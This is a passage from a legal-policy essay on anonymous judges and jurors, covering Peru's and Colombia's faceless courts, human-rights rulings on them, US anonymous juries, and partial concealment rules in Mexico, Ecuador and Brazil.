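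The judges did acquit people, which is some evidence in their favour. In 1995 the Supreme Court reportedly ordered retrials, many because of technical errors, for hundreds of prisoners whom lower courts had acquitted. If the trial judges had done what the government wanted, there would have been far fewer acquittals to overturn. But anonymous judges also heard the appeals, and the head of the Supreme Court, a government appointee, chose them.

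Even a final acquittal might not free a defendant. A faceless military court acquitted María Elena Loayza Tamayo of treason in 1993, but the authorities kept her in detention and passed her case to the civilian courts. A faceless civilian court then sentenced her to 20 years for terrorism on the same facts. In September 1997 the Inter-American Court found that Peru had tried her twice for the same conduct, and the government released her the following month.

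### How the system ended

A law published on 12 October 1996 in effect gave the faceless courts another year, requiring named judges, chosen by rota, to take over terrorism cases from 15 October 1997. IFEX (1997), a network of free-expression groups, reported that the civilian faceless courts closed on schedule. Amnesty International's *Peru* (1997), published the same day, called this "only one step towards fair trials". Human-rights groups told Cumaraswamy that the military courts continued to use faceless judges.

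The convictions remained in place for years. On 3 January 2003, after Fujimori's government had fallen, Peru's Constitutional Court struck down several parts of the 1992 decree, including the ban on recusal, the power to hold suspects incommunicado and the rule that convicts spend their first year in isolation. It did not strike down the article on secret identities, presumably because the 1996 law had already made it obsolete. In February 2003, the government issued decrees for annulling the convictions and holding new trials. One covered civilians whom military courts had convicted of treason, and another covered cases that secret judges and prosecutors had handled in the civilian courts.

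At retrials in 2006, named civilian judges sentenced Abimael Guzmán, the leader of the Shining Path, to life imprisonment, and Víctor Polay Campos, the leader of the MRTA, to 32 years. Peru could evidently convict its most dangerous prisoners without hiding the judges. But both groups were far weaker by then, so the retrials are weak evidence of what would have happened to named judges in 1992.

### What the accused loses along with the name

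Lawyers who object to faceless judges often say simply that the accused has a right to know who is judging him. That right protects several things, some of which would be easier than others to protect without revealing the judge's identity.

A defendant who knows his judge's name can look up the judge's career and object if he finds a problem with the judge's competence, meaning the authority and ability to try the case. Defendants in Peru had to take their anonymous judges' competence on trust, even though only one of the five people on a typical military tribunal had legal training, and a civilian court might include judges who had never handled a terrorism case.

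Peru's decree also barred defendants from seeking the recusal of judges or court staff, much as Colombia's had. Secrecy made this ban almost unavoidable, because if defendants could challenge judges based on guesses, the court's rulings on those challenges would gradually reveal who the judge was.

The accused also needs to see that the judge is independent of the state, the opposing party in a terrorism case. Named judges in Peru were already under pressure. In June 1997 a Supreme Court panel transferred three Lima judges who had granted habeas corpus petitions from former soldiers and drawn complaints from the military courts. Because the judges' identities were public, the transfers became a scandal that reached the UN. If the judges had been faceless, the government could have moved them without anyone outside the courts noticing.

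El Salvador followed a similar sequence. In 2021 its legislature replaced the judges of the constitutional chamber and forced roughly a third of the country's judges to retire. In March 2022, at the start of a mass round-up of suspected gang members, it allowed courts to keep judges' identities secret in organised-crime cases. The gangs may well have been a danger to judges, but secrecy also makes it harder to see how new judges behave when a government has just replaced the ones it disliked.

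Finally, the public loses a way to hold judges accountable. Cumaraswamy argued that nobody could tell whether a faceless judge had improper motives for a conviction. When rulings are unsigned, observers also can't notice that a particular judge always accepts police evidence or never convicts a soldier, because they can see only the record of the whole court.

Supporters of anonymity can reply, as Colombia's government did, that fear also destroys judges' independence. The UN Human Rights Committee, which monitors compliance with the main UN treaty on civil and political rights, also says that states must protect judges from intimidation as well as from conflicts of interest. Hiding a judge may reduce pressure from terrorists but make pressure from the government harder to detect. Whether anonymity is justified depends on which threat is greater, and in Peru after April 1992 the government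 was a serious threat.

### Four Chileans before an air force court

The leading case began in October 1993, when Peruvian police arrested Jaime Castillo Petruzzi and three other Chileans and accused them of belonging to the MRTA. The authorities held them for about 36 days before taking them to a military judge. They were blindfolded or hooded when they gave their first statements. An air force court tried them for treason on a base closed to the public.

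Military prosecutors filed the indictment on 2 January 1994. The defence lawyers first saw the case file on 6 January, for a very short time, and the next day the court sentenced three of the four defendants to life imprisonment. The lawyers were never able to question the DINCOTE officers who had built the case. Two military courts decided they had no jurisdiction over the fourth defendant, Alejandro Astorga Valdez, but the highest military court overruled them and sentenced him to life, using new evidence his lawyer had not seen.

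In May 1999 the Inter-American Court of Human Rights unanimously declared the proceedings invalid and ordered a new trial in the ordinary courts. Even Vidal-Ramírez agreed, though he dissented on some other points. He thought, for example, that the circumstances justified closed hearings.

The Court's reasoning on the right to an independent and impartial tribunal was mostly about the army. Military courts exist to discipline soldiers, and civilians have no military duties to breach. The armed forces were also fighting the insurgents they were putting on trial. The minister responsible for the armed forces appointed the top military judges, who controlled the promotions of the judges below them. The Court therefore concluded that the tribunals were neither independent nor impartial.

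The Court turned to anonymity only after that. It said that anonymity kept the defendants from assessing their judges' competence, a problem that the ban on recusal made worse. In the English text, the judges could not recuse themselves, but the decree banned challenges against them. The Court would almost certainly have reached the same result if the officers had been named.

Peru responded by announcing its withdrawal from the Court's jurisdiction. In two other cases, the Court ruled that the withdrawal had no immediate effect (Bucherer, *Castillo Petruzzi*, 2001). After Fujimori fell, Peru returned to the Court's jurisdiction. In 2003 a civilian court with named judges retried Castillo Petruzzi and sentenced him to 23 years.

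### Is anonymity itself the violation?

This question matters because human-rights law lets a state limit only some parts of a fair trial, even in an emergency. The American Convention allows closed hearings where the interests of justice require them. The UN Human Rights Committee, however, describes the right to a competent, independent and impartial tribunal as an absolute right with no exceptions. Enough violence might therefore justify hiding a judge if this only makes the trial less public, but not if it makes the tribunal less than impartial.

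The early rulings do not settle this, because the faceless courts had so many other faults. In Loayza Tamayo's case, the Inter-American Court did not need to decide whether the military judges were independent, since they had acquitted her. The UN Committee went further in Polay Campos v. Peru (1997), brought by the wife of the MRTA leader. Faceless judges had tried him inside a remote prison and given him a life sentence. The Committee said that a tribunal must be independent and impartial and must also appear so. It said a system of faceless judges could not guarantee either, because the judges might include serving soldiers. That objection depends on both anonymity and the possibility of military judges, so a law that allowed only civilians to serve would weaken it.

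The Committee relied on narrower grounds in its Colombian cases. As in Guerra de la Espriella's case, it found violations in the trials of Miguel Rodríguez Orejuela, a leader of the Cali cartel, and Manuel Becerra Barney, a former comptroller general, because neither man had received an oral hearing.

Cumaraswamy objected to the anonymity more directly. In Peru he argued partly that it was unnecessary, since he had heard of no terrorist attacks on judges between 1992 and 1997 and the judges said they were easy to identify anyway. A defender could answer that anonymity may have prevented such attacks. But his objection does not depend on how dangerous the country is. The following week he visited Colombia, where he accepted that judges were targets. In *Report on the mission of the Special Rapporteur to Colombia*, Cumaraswamy (1998) still concluded that the accused in any criminal trial has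 a basic right to know who is judging him.

The UN Human Rights Committee returned to the subject in *General Comment No. 32* (2007), its guide to the right to a fair trial. The UN's press summary (UN Geneva, 2007) reported that tribunals with faceless judges did not meet basic standards. The Committee's own wording is more careful. It said that such courts often suffer from the judges' anonymity and other irregularities, such as excluding the public, restricting contact with lawyers and barring questions to the police. It found that tribunals "in circumstances such as these", with or without faceless judges, do not meet basic standards. Read closely, the passage condemns the combination of practices that Peru and Colombia used and counts anonymity as one of the defects, but it does not quite say that anonymity alone would make an otherwise fair trial unfair.

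The Inter-American Court came closer to that position in later judgments. In García Asto and Ramírez Rojas v. Peru (2005), the faceless judges had sat in the ordinary civilian courts, so the Court could not object that military officers were judging civilians. It still found a violation of the right to an independent and impartial tribunal. In J. v. Peru (2013), it stated a general rule that trials before judges with secret identities breach the Convention, because the accused cannot assess the judges or find out whether there are grounds for recusal. In the case of Lori Berenson (2004), an American whom a faceless military court had sentenced to life, the Court condemned that trial but largely accepted her later conviction by a civilian court with named judges.

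Vernes v. France (2011) isolates the issue better because it did not involve terrorism or soldiers. France's stock-market regulator had penalised a financier without telling him which of its members made the decision. The European Court of Human Rights found that this violated his right to an impartial tribunal, because he could not check whether any of them had a reason to be biased. It found that the lack of a public hearing was a separate violation. France had no security reason for withholding the names, so the case does not show how the court would weigh a real threat to the decision-makers.

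Taken together, the rulings probably condemn hiding a judge's identity from the accused, even in a civilian court. The Inter-American Court has said so explicitly, and its reason, that the accused cannot seek recusal, applies even if the trial is otherwise fair. But none of these cases involved a court that hid its judges and did everything else properly, with open hearings, full questioning of witnesses and an independent check for conflicts of interest. A government that set up such a court could argue that it had dealt with the reason behind the rule, but the Inter-American Court's wording would count against it.

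### Could somebody else check the judge?

The obvious reply to the recusal argument is that the accused does not need to know the judge's name as long as somebody trustworthy does. The UN Committee seems to have anticipated this, since its criticism of faceless courts applies even if an independent authority has verified the judges' identity and status. But the Committee does not explain why verification is not enough, so the reply still needs to be assessed on its merits.

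Peru had no independent check. Under the decree, the presidents of the courts and the country's senior prosecutors devised and safeguarded the judges' secret codes. Even if each of them handled only their own institution's codes, several owed their jobs to the government that had purged the judiciary in 1992. The decree also did not require any of them to look for conflicts of interest on a defendant's behalf. Colombia's sealed witness records are not an encouraging precedent, since they did not stop prosecutors from presenting one witness as several.

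A better design could probably restore some of the safeguards the accused loses when judges are anonymous. An independent body could certify that every judge in the pool is a civilian with legal training, a permanent post and experience of criminal trials. Publishing these facts would not identify anyone, because they apply to the whole pool. Certification would answer much of the objection about competence and the concern in Polay Campos's case that anonymous judges might be soldiers.

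Conflicts of interest are harder to detect because the checker and the defendant each know only part of what matters. The checker can find out about the judge's family, property and past cases, but perhaps only the defendant knows that his father once had a violent dispute over land with the judge's brother-in-law. A check of official records alone would miss that.

A court could ask the defence for a list of people with a grudge against the defendant, and let the checker compare it with the judge's relatives and associates. This would catch some conflicts that neither side could find alone. But if the defence learned that its list had led to a judge being replaced, it would know that the judge had a connection to someone on it, and a criminal organisation could submit lists designed to exploit this. The checker could reduce the risk by making the comparison before the trial and never announcing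 the result, though the defendant would then have no evidence that anyone had read his list.

The same difficulty applies to independence from the state. A defendant would have less reason to trust an ombudsman's word in a country where the government had just dismissed most of the Supreme Court than in one where the ombudsman regularly embarrasses the government. Governments that carry out such dismissals have been among the keenest to hide their judges. The European and UN bodies consider whether a tribunal appears impartial as well as whether it is, and an official's private assurance does little to make it appear so if the defendant sees that official as part of the same state.

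The public could still hold anonymous judges partly accountable if each judge kept the same code for years. Lawyers and journalists could then see that judge 17 convicted nearly everyone, and demand an explanation, without knowing who judge 17 was. Peru's decree instead required officials to change the codes periodically for security. The concern was reasonable, because a long series of rulings under one code gives an attacker more material for working out who wrote them. But once the codes changed, nobody outside the courts could tell which bad judgments came from the same judge.

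## The case for hiding jurors under conditions: anonymous juries in the United States

American courts keep their judges' names public, but since 1977 they have sometimes hidden the jurors'. The country's first fully anonymous jury tried Leroy "Nicky" Barnes, the reputed head of Harlem's largest drug network, and 14 co-defendants in a federal court in New York. Abramovsky and Edelstein (1999), in *Anonymous Juries*, recount how it happened. Before the trial, a caller warned that a government informer would be dead if he did anything, and another potential witness was murdered on the eve of the trial. Nobody had threatened a juror. Prosecutors asked the judge to sequester the jurors (isolate them until the verdict), but not to hide their names. He did that on his own initiative and refused to hear the defence's objections.

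The judge withheld the jurors' names, addresses, religions and ethnic backgrounds from both sides. The lawyers could learn which county a potential juror lived in but not which neighbourhood, and the judge forbade them to investigate jurors outside court. Voir dire was still long and covered more than 150 people. The jury deliberated for three days and convicted 11 of the 15 defendants, including Barnes, who received a life sentence.

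Anonymity did not protect this jury from bribery. *A Jury of Your [Redacted]* (Mangat, 2018) reports that one defendant learned that an acquaintance was on the jury, and that Barnes and others paid $75,000 for the juror's vote. The go-between secretly told the juror to vote not guilty only for him. The judge had hidden the jurors' names but not their faces, and 15 defendants could see them for weeks.

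### What the appeal court accepted

In 1979 the Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit, which covers New York, Connecticut and Vermont, upheld the procedure. It said that voir dire exists to find people who cannot be impartial, not to help lawyers assemble the jury they would like. The court held that the Constitution did not entitle the defence to every fact that might be useful, and that it was enough for the trial court to have asked potential jurors about the people, places and issues likely to come up at trial.

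The court also thought that anonymity made jurors more impartial, because a juror who fears for his family cannot judge freely. Colombia's government later made the same argument about judges. The court did not require an actual threat to the jurors, since the circumstances suggested enough danger. It cited three earlier cases of reported bribery or intimidation in the same district, although Abramovsky and Edelstein point out that nobody proved tampering in any of them.

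Judge Meskill dissented, mainly because lawyers who know little about potential jurors cannot sensibly use peremptory challenges, which let each side remove a limited number of them without giving a reason. When the full court declined to rehear the case, Judge Oakes called the procedure "almost Kafka-esque". He predicted that other judges in drug cases would follow it as seagulls follow a lobster boat.

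Anonymous juries remained mostly a New York practice until the mid-1980s, but by 2018 every federal circuit had used one. The Supreme Court had still not said when judges may use them, which left the appeals courts to write the rules.

### The federal test

Most federal appeals courts now use a two-part test. The trial judge must first find a strong reason to believe that the jury needs protection. The judge must then take reasonable precautions to limit prejudice to the defendant and protect his basic rights.

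For the first part, judges usually look at five factors: whether the defendant is involved in organised crime, whether he belongs to a group able to harm jurors, whether he has previously tried to interfere with the courts or witnesses, whether he faces a long sentence or a large financial penalty, and whether publicity might expose the jurors to intimidation or harassment.

In United States v. Shryock (2003), the Ninth Circuit, which covers the western states, upheld an anonymous jury on these grounds. *Unaccountable at the Founding* (Langhofer, 2006) describes the defendants as mobsters, drug lords and killers. Their involvement in organised crime satisfied the first factor, and their violence left little doubt about the second. Their long history of threatening, attacking and killing potential witnesses satisfied the third. Nine of them received life sentences, so the fourth was equally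 clear, and the judge hardly needed the fifth. He permanently sealed the names, addresses and workplaces of the jurors and their spouses, and the jurors never came forward.

The court reasonably inferred a danger to jurors, even though the defendants' record involved witnesses. Someone who murders witnesses to avoid prison would probably not hesitate to threaten a juror, although killing a juror usually leads to a substitute or a new trial, while killing a witness can destroy evidence for good.

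Shryock is an easy case under almost any test. Courts do not require all five factors, and the Ninth Circuit told judges to weigh the circumstances as a whole. According to *When the Jury is Your Client*, the law firm Markowitz Herbold's account of defending an anonymous jury, heavy press coverage can be enough by itself. The judge in the 2000 corruption trial of Edwin Edwards, a former governor of Louisiana, granted anonymity even though nobody suggested that Edwards would have jurors killed. The defendants had allegedly tampered with witnesses and tried to bribe a judge, they faced long sentences, and reporters had tracked down jurors in a related trial despite an order protecting them.

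Appeal courts rarely overturn these decisions, since they ask only whether the trial judge acted unreasonably or without evidence. One exception was United States v. Sanchez (1996), in which the Fifth Circuit found no good reason to hide the jurors' identities from a police officer accused of coercing women into sex. He had no links to organised crime, had not interfered with the courts and had attracted little publicity.

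Mangat objects to two of the factors. Federal crimes routinely carry long sentences, so the fourth factor applies to many defendants who pose no danger. A long sentence gives a defendant more reason to want an acquittal, but this only matters if he also has some means of reaching a juror. Mangat's more serious objection is that the judge has to form a view on whether the defendant belongs to a criminal organisation before hearing the evidence, when that is often the question the jury has to decide.

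Abramovsky and Edelstein propose a stricter test, under which the prosecution would have to prove at a hearing, with credible evidence, that the defendant plans to tamper with the jury in the present case. They argue that prosecutors in drug and Mafia cases have plenty of informers who could warn them of such plans. But this test would not protect jurors from a plot that no informer had heard about, and a defendant who had killed several witnesses could still demand the jurors' names.

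### What judges tell jurors about the numbers

The second part of the test exists because anonymity may frighten the jurors it protects. A juror who receives a number might conclude that the judge thinks the defendant is dangerous, which is hard to reconcile with presuming him innocent. Judges therefore usually give jurors a neutral reason for the anonymity.

In United States v. Thomas (1985), a case involving alleged mob-style killings, the judge told jurors that they had numbers because the trial might attract publicity. He said the press and public might be curious about everyone involved and might pry into jurors' private lives or influence them with outside opinions. He did not mention any danger from the defendants. Other judges have told jurors that the practice is common in federal courts, or that it prevents contact with either side.

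Abramovsky and Edelstein doubt that jurors believe this. In the surveys they cite, between 16 and 29 percent of Americans said they had served on a jury. Even at the lower figure, a random group of 12 would have about an 88 percent chance of including someone who had served before and might know that jurors are not normally anonymous. The press may also have reported the prosecution's real reasons for wanting anonymity. In his closing speech at the trial that finally convicted John Gotti, head of the Gambino crime family, the prosecutor told the anonymous jurors they would be "less than human" if they felt no concern about such a man.

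The explanation may also be untrue. A New Jersey court refused to seat an anonymous jury in 1992 partly because it would have had to mislead the jurors about why they were anonymous. Publicity was a concern in Edwards's case, so a judge could honestly mention it. In a case like Thomas, publicity was at most part of the reason. The neutral explanation is therefore least truthful when the defendant looks most dangerous, which is also when he most needs its protection.

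Defenders of anonymity reply that nobody knows how jurors react to it. Wertheim's *Anonymous Juries* (1986) called the objection's assumptions about juror psychology dubious, and in 1988 a federal appeals court dismissed such predictions as speculation. Mangat cites a mock-jury experiment in which anonymous jurors convicted more often, but real anonymous juries have acquitted defendants. One acquitted Edwards in the autumn of 2000, after another had convicted him of separate charges that spring.

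### Numbers for everyone

King (1996), in *Nameless Justice*, proposed to remove the stigma by making anonymity routine in criminal trials, at least in cities. If every jury were identified by number, she argued, jurors could infer nothing from it about the defendant in front of them. One defence lawyer compared this to airport metal detectors, which would alarm passengers more if only the most dangerous flights had them. Judges could also stop inventing explanations and truthfully say that the court protects all jurors from anyone who might want to bother them.

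Under King's plan, court records would refer to jurors only by number, and a few court employees would hold the list matching numbers to names. In the federal court that tried Barnes, even the judge did not know the names, and according to a manual she cites, only the payroll clerk needs them. Her plan would let lawyers obtain a name if they showed that it was likely to lead to evidence of bias or misconduct serious enough to remove the juror or overturn the verdict. That would be hard to show, since they would often need the name to find the evidence.

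King's evidence that jurors are afraid is mixed. A magazine survey in which 84 percent of respondents wanted anonymity in all criminal cases is weak evidence, because readers chose whether to answer. Two judges in Los Angeles County provided a somewhat better test by offering anonymity to every juror. One reported that only six or seven of 2,800 people called for jury service chose to have their names made public. But King acknowledges that the way a judge asks the question affects the answer, and a higher court stopped the experiment after public defenders complained.

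She also gives examples of jurors who had good reason to be afraid. After a San Francisco jury convicted Dan White of killing the mayor and a city supervisor, jurors received death threats, and one slept with an axe. In Florida, a kidnapping victim wrote to the jurors who had acquitted his alleged captor, saying he hoped someone close to them would die a lingering death. After reports of the letters, the share of people who failed to turn up for jury service doubled. These examples support hiding jurors from the public more than from the defence, since neither the threats nor the letters seem to have come from a defendant.

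Abramovsky and Edelstein answer that in 200 years of American trials, no juror had died because of jury service. Courts convicted Al Capone and Lucky Luciano after reading the jurors' names aloud, and nobody harmed those jurors. This is good evidence that jurors in ordinary cases don't need hiding, but weaker evidence about threats and bribes, which may never come to light if they work. King lists several cases in which callers threatened jurors or offered them money, and some of these led to retrials.

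They also argue that routine anonymity would present every defendant as a threat to jurors. King's argument is probably stronger here. General suspicion of defendants is bad, but it at least does not single one out, and many jurors would soon treat a number as an administrative detail. It matters more whether routine anonymity would give up useful information in thousands of cases where nobody was in danger. Colombia's faceless courts made a similar mistake with judges.

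### What a name adds to voir dire

King thinks lawyers lose little of value when jurors' names and addresses are withheld. She argues that a name mostly suggests ethnicity, which is a poor reason for removing a juror, and that lawyers can use questionnaires to ask about nearly everything else. In the federal trial of the police officers who beat Rodney King, jurors filled in a questionnaire of more than 50 pages. She describes an imaginary juror whose age, job, district, politics, newspapers and hobbies the lawyers know in detail, and asks what his name and address would add.

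King also expects anonymous jurors to answer voir dire questions more honestly. In one study, researchers interviewed 190 former jurors from serious criminal trials and found that about a quarter had not disclosed during voir dire that they or a relative had been the victim of a crime. The researchers thought embarrassment might explain some of these omissions, although other jurors may have misunderstood the question. One of the Los Angeles judges said jurors were more forthcoming when he promised them anonymity, but King admits he was hardly neutral.

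A Massachusetts robbery case, Commonwealth v. DuPont (1998), is a concrete answer to her question. The defendant was accused of robbing a pharmacy, and someone had recently robbed another pharmacy in a similar way. Without the jurors' addresses, his lawyer could not tell whether any of them lived near the other pharmacy. A good questionnaire might have revealed this, but only if somebody had thought to include the question.

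Lawyers can also use jurors' names to check what they say. George Pape lied during voir dire at Gotti's first federal trial, where the jury was anonymous. He had earlier been a character witness for a man connected to the Westies, an Irish-American gang with ties to Gotti's organisation. Pape then offered to sell his vote to Gotti's side. City Journal reports that a court later convicted a juror in one of Gotti's trials of taking $60,000 to guarantee a hung jury. The jury acquitted Gotti. Abramovsky and Edelstein argue that prosecutors would probably have discovered Pape's connections if they had known his name.

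Pape's case is strong evidence against using anonymous juries when the court vets jurors only by their own answers, since he could have lied on a longer questionnaire too. Anonymity also did not stop Pape, who wanted to be found. But knowing his name might not have saved the trial either. Abramovsky and Edelstein note that the FBI knew of possible tampering and did not tell the prosecutors, to protect its own operations.

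Court employees could solve part of this problem by checking jurors' names against criminal records and past court appearances before the trial. They could then remove jurors who posed an obvious risk without identifying them to either side. As with hidden judges, the check could miss private grudges, and it would not help lawyers who want to watch what jurors post online during the trial. In *Sua Sponte*, an article urging caution about anonymous juries, Judge Burke (2021) warns that lawyers may not discover misconduct online until the trial is over.

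### Jurors at the founding

Defendants have also argued that anonymous juries violate the Sixth Amendment right to a public trial, which they say depends on jurors having to answer to their neighbours for the verdict. Langhofer argues that the amendment's drafters did not share this view.

An early draft would have preserved all the "accustomed requisites" of jury trials, which at the time probably included knowing who the jurors were. Congress dropped the phrase in 1789. The following year it passed a statute that entitled defendants in capital cases to a list of the jurors' names and addresses, at least three days before a treason trial and two days before any other capital trial. Langhofer suggests that if the Constitution had already guaranteed this, Congress would not have needed the statute and would not have limited the right to capital cases.

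Langhofer also looks at what writers of the period thought publicity was for. William Blackstone and other authorities said it would shame partial judges and lying witnesses, but did not mention jurors. Some delegates who debated the Constitution wanted local juries because local people would know the parties and the facts. Langhofer found none who argued that neighbours would keep the jurors honest.

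The record contains some evidence for the other side. In a 1774 letter, the First Continental Congress told the people of Quebec that jurors could not injure a defendant without injuring their own reputations. Thomas Jefferson wanted voters to elect jurors. Langhofer treats the letter as an isolated remark and notes that Jefferson's idea was never adopted.

His evidence makes it unlikely that the founders meant to require named jurors in every case, but their silence is weak evidence of what they would have thought of anonymous ones. In a small town, everyone in the courtroom could recognise the jurors, so writers had little reason to defend a safeguard that nobody could have removed. The argument also concerns only the right to a public trial, so a defendant could still complain that anonymity kept him from finding out whether the jury was impartial.

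The 1790 law survives in amended form. It gives federal defendants facing execution a statutory right to the jurors' names, unless the list might endanger someone's life or safety. Defendants facing life in prison generally have no such right in federal court.

### Hiding jurors from the public

The press has its own objections. Gauthier (2000), in *Secret Justice*, a guide published by the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press, argues that secrecy makes misconduct easier because reporters cannot investigate who is on a jury. Reporters might have discovered Pape's connections, for example. Linda Lightfoot, who edited a newspaper in Baton Rouge, wanted the names of Edwards's jurors because they had decided an important part of Louisiana's history. She said they might be willing to talk in four years even if they did not want to at the time.

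Courts can meet part of this objection by delaying disclosure. In a Massachusetts case in 1987, a federal judge allowed the public to learn the jurors' names seven days after the verdict. The delay gives people time to calm down and still lets reporters investigate, though a week would not deter anyone planning revenge. Reporters do not always need to publish a name. Lightfoot's newspaper found one of the jurors who had acquitted Edwards and interviewed her without identifying her. She said that the prosecutors had failed to call important witnesses.

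The Seventh Circuit, which covers Illinois, Indiana and Wisconsin, calls a jury anonymous if the jurors' names are withheld from the defendant and confidential if they are withheld only from the public. An anonymous jury has to pass the usual two-part test. For a confidential jury, the court presumes that judicial records are open and asks whether there is a good enough reason to close them. Mangat wants other courts to adopt this approach, because the ordinary test allows a judge to keep names from the defence when the only problem is the press.

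He gives the example of a police officer tried over the death of Freddie Gray, a Black man fatally injured in police custody in Baltimore in 2015. The judge ordered an anonymous jury because of intense media attention. The officer was unlikely to threaten anyone, so keeping the names from the lawyers would have given the jurors little protection. A confidential jury would have addressed the danger from media attention.

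Two trials of Donald Trump in Manhattan show that both arrangements remain in use. In the state criminal trial that ended with his conviction in May 2024, the judge withheld the jurors' names from the public but not from the lawyers, as TribLive noted. In the federal civil trial in January 2024 over how much Trump owed the writer E. Jean Carroll for defaming her, Judge Lewis Kaplan kept the jurors' names from the lawyers as well.

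State law explains much of the difference. New York's courts have read its jury statute as allowing judges to withhold jurors' addresses but not their names. In 2017 an appeal court ordered a new trial for four reputed gang members because the judge had used an anonymous jury. A dissenting judge replied that anyone with a phone can now use such details to find a juror's family relationships and employment before leaving the courthouse. He was right that the compromise protects jurors less than it did when New York adopted it in 1983, because people can now often find an address from a name.

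Where the main danger comes from strangers, as it probably did in both Trump trials, hiding jurors' names from the public provides most of the protection. Telling the lawyers the names adds some risk of a leak but lets them check jurors for bias. Where the defendant himself is the danger, the court could still give his lawyers the names and forbid them to tell him. Abramovsky and Edelstein prefer this to full anonymity, but it depends on lawyers keeping a secret from a client who may be both persuasive and frightening.

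### Why a juror is not a judge

Abramovsky and Edelstein warn that accepting hidden jurors could lead to hidden judges. They say Peru's masked judges arguably differ from anonymous juries only in degree. One federal judge predicted that courts would put judges under hoods next. American courts have not done so in the decades since Barnes, and there are good reasons to treat judges and jurors differently.

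King's main reason is that the public is supposed to hold judges accountable, but not jurors. A judge hears cases for years, and voters or politicians can remove a bad one. Jurors usually decide one case, they deliberate in secret, and nobody reappoints or dismisses them over their verdicts. If anything, the system is meant to protect them from public opinion. Anonymity would also hide a judge's record of past rulings, but a juror who serves once has no such record.

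Judges also usually explain their decisions, and an appeal court can correct their reasoning. Jurors normally give no reasons even when everyone knows their names, so anonymity conceals less about how they decided. Mangat proposes requiring anonymous juries to explain their verdicts, which he thinks would make jurors more careful. Some courts fear that this requirement would limit a jury's freedom to acquit for reasons of conscience.

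The method of selection matters too. In Peru, a government that had just purged the courts could influence the choice of hidden judges. American courts summon jurors from the general population, and both sides can question them and remove some of them. Those who remain sit in view of the defendant while a named judge runs the trial, usually in public. A government that wanted to pack an anonymous jury would have to corrupt the selection process, and in most cases it would need all 12 votes to convict.

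Unanimity gives less protection against a defendant who wants to avoid conviction, since he can prevent a verdict by bribing one juror. Courts also know less about a juror than about a judge, who has usually trained for years and been vetted in some way. They may have questioned the juror for less than an hour. So hiding jurors mostly makes bias and corruption harder to detect, whereas the main harm of hiding judges is to accountability.

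## The case for hiding part of a judge's identity: Mexico, Brazil and Ecuador

Supporters of partial concealment think Colombia and Peru could have hidden much of what an attacker needs to find a judge and still let someone check the judge for bias. An attacker needs to know the judge's address, car, daily route and face, while a defendant checking for bias needs to know the judge's career, relatives and past cases. The name is useful to both, because each can use it to look up the rest.

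Mexico, Ecuador and Brazil have each adopted rules that hide part of a judge's identity. All three accept the jurisdiction of the Inter-American Court, which has ruled that trials before judges with secret identities breach the American Convention. A rule that keeps the judge's name from the accused is therefore harder to defend legally.

| | Mexico (2024 reform) | Ecuador (2026 protocol) | Brazil (2012 law) |
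|---|---|---|---|
| What the court hides | The judge's identity, in organised-crime cases | The judge's image, in high-risk online hearings | How each of three judges voted |
| From whom | Left to a later law | Anyone watching the hearing | The parties and the public |
| Who authorises it | The Judicial Administration Body | The Judicial Council, but each judge chooses whether to use it | The judge in charge of the case, who must give reasons |
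| Who keeps the name | Presumably the same body | The Council, and the case file if it names the judge as usual | Nobody needs to, because all three judges sign |
| How the accused can seek recusal | By an ordinary request, which is hard to make without a name | By an ordinary request, if he knows the name | By an ordinary request, though he may learn two of the names late |

### Mexico's unfinished rule

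In June 2020 gunmen killed Uriel Villegas Ortiz, a Mexican federal judge, and his wife at their home in Colima. He had handled a case involving the son of the Jalisco New Generation Cartel's leader. Four years later Mexico passed a constitutional reform that made judges stand for election. The reform also amended Article 20 to let the new Judicial Administration Body, which runs the federal courts, take measures to protect judges' safety and identities in organised-crime cases. It left the procedure to an ordinary law.

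That sentence is vague enough to support either a court as secretive as Peru's or a rule that only keeps judges' names out of the newspapers. When Mexicans elected the first judges under the reform in June 2025, Congress had apparently not yet written the procedure for hiding judges' identities.

After the reform, Mexico's code of criminal procedure still lets a party ask for a judge's removal on grounds such as kinship or friendship with someone in the case. But a law that hid the judge's name from the accused would take away the information he needs to use that right. Silvia Delgado, who was elected as a criminal judge in the state of Chihuahua in 2025, had once been on the defence team of Joaquín "El Chapo" Guzmán, the former head of the Sinaloa cartel. Defending an accused man is not misconduct, but a defendant from a rival cartel would want to know about it, and he could not raise it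 as an objection if he knew the judge only by a number.

Someone else would then have to check for conflicts of interest, most obviously the Judicial Administration Body. The president appoints one of its five members, the Senate another and the Supreme Court the other three. This spreads the power more widely than Peru did. But the governing party and its allies held the presidency and about two-thirds of the Senate when the reform passed, and voters now elect the Supreme Court from candidates nominated by the three branches of government. A defendant in a politically sensitive case might therefore have little confidence in this body's assurance that the judge has no conflicts.

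Judicial elections also make hiding judges harder. The electoral authority published candidates' profiles and photographs, and voters chose federal judges by region and area of law. An attacker can start with an official list of the people who might be hearing a case. If a region has five criminal judges, he has a one-in-five chance of guessing right, which was enough to make an approach profitable in the earlier illustrative example. If he sees the judge's face at a hearing, he can identify the judge from the campaign photographs.

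The published profiles let a defendant check the qualifications of everyone who might be judging him, which defendants in Peru could not do. But most of Mexico's elected judges can stand for re-election, and voters cannot assess a judge whose most important rulings are anonymous, so it is hard to see how these judges can answer to voters.

### A face behind an avatar

Ecuador's Judicial Council, which runs and disciplines the courts, chose to hide judges' appearance, a detail less useful to the defence. *Jueces podrán usar avatares para proteger su identidad en audiencias* (2026), from the television channel Teleamazonas, reported on 7 August that "institutional avatars" could replace the images of judges and court staff in high-risk online hearings. Four days later, the channel's *Así funcionarán los avatares digitales para jueces, víctimas y testigos en audiencias* (2026) reported that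 victims and witnesses could be covered too.

The Council's president, Mercedes Caicedo, defended the protocol, and the Council denied that it created faceless judges. Jimenez Mora reported that judges would use the avatars voluntarily. The day before, Jimenez Mora had reported the Council's view that leaving the judge unidentified would not affect the proceedings. That view is consistent with the Council's denial only if the Council means that viewers will be unable to identify the judge by sight.

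The denial is fair if the accused learns the judge's name from the case file or a signed ruling, because he can then look up the judge's record and ask for recusal. Not seeing the judge's face puts him at little disadvantage, although he might have recognised a neighbour whose name he never knew. If the file and the ruling also leave out the name, the avatar hides the judge's identity just as Colombia's one-way mirror did, whatever the Council calls it.

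The better Ecuador answers the recusal objection, the less the avatar protects judges. A gang that has a judge's name can look for his photograph online, and its members may already have seen him at an earlier in-person hearing. The avatar mainly stops people from recording the judge's face on screen and sharing the clip. That might deter a defendant's angry relative, but probably not an organisation that can pay someone to do an hour's research.

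In practice, the parties also can't see who is behind an avatar. A court official would have to confirm that the assigned judge was present throughout, and the defence still couldn't tell whether the judge was listening.

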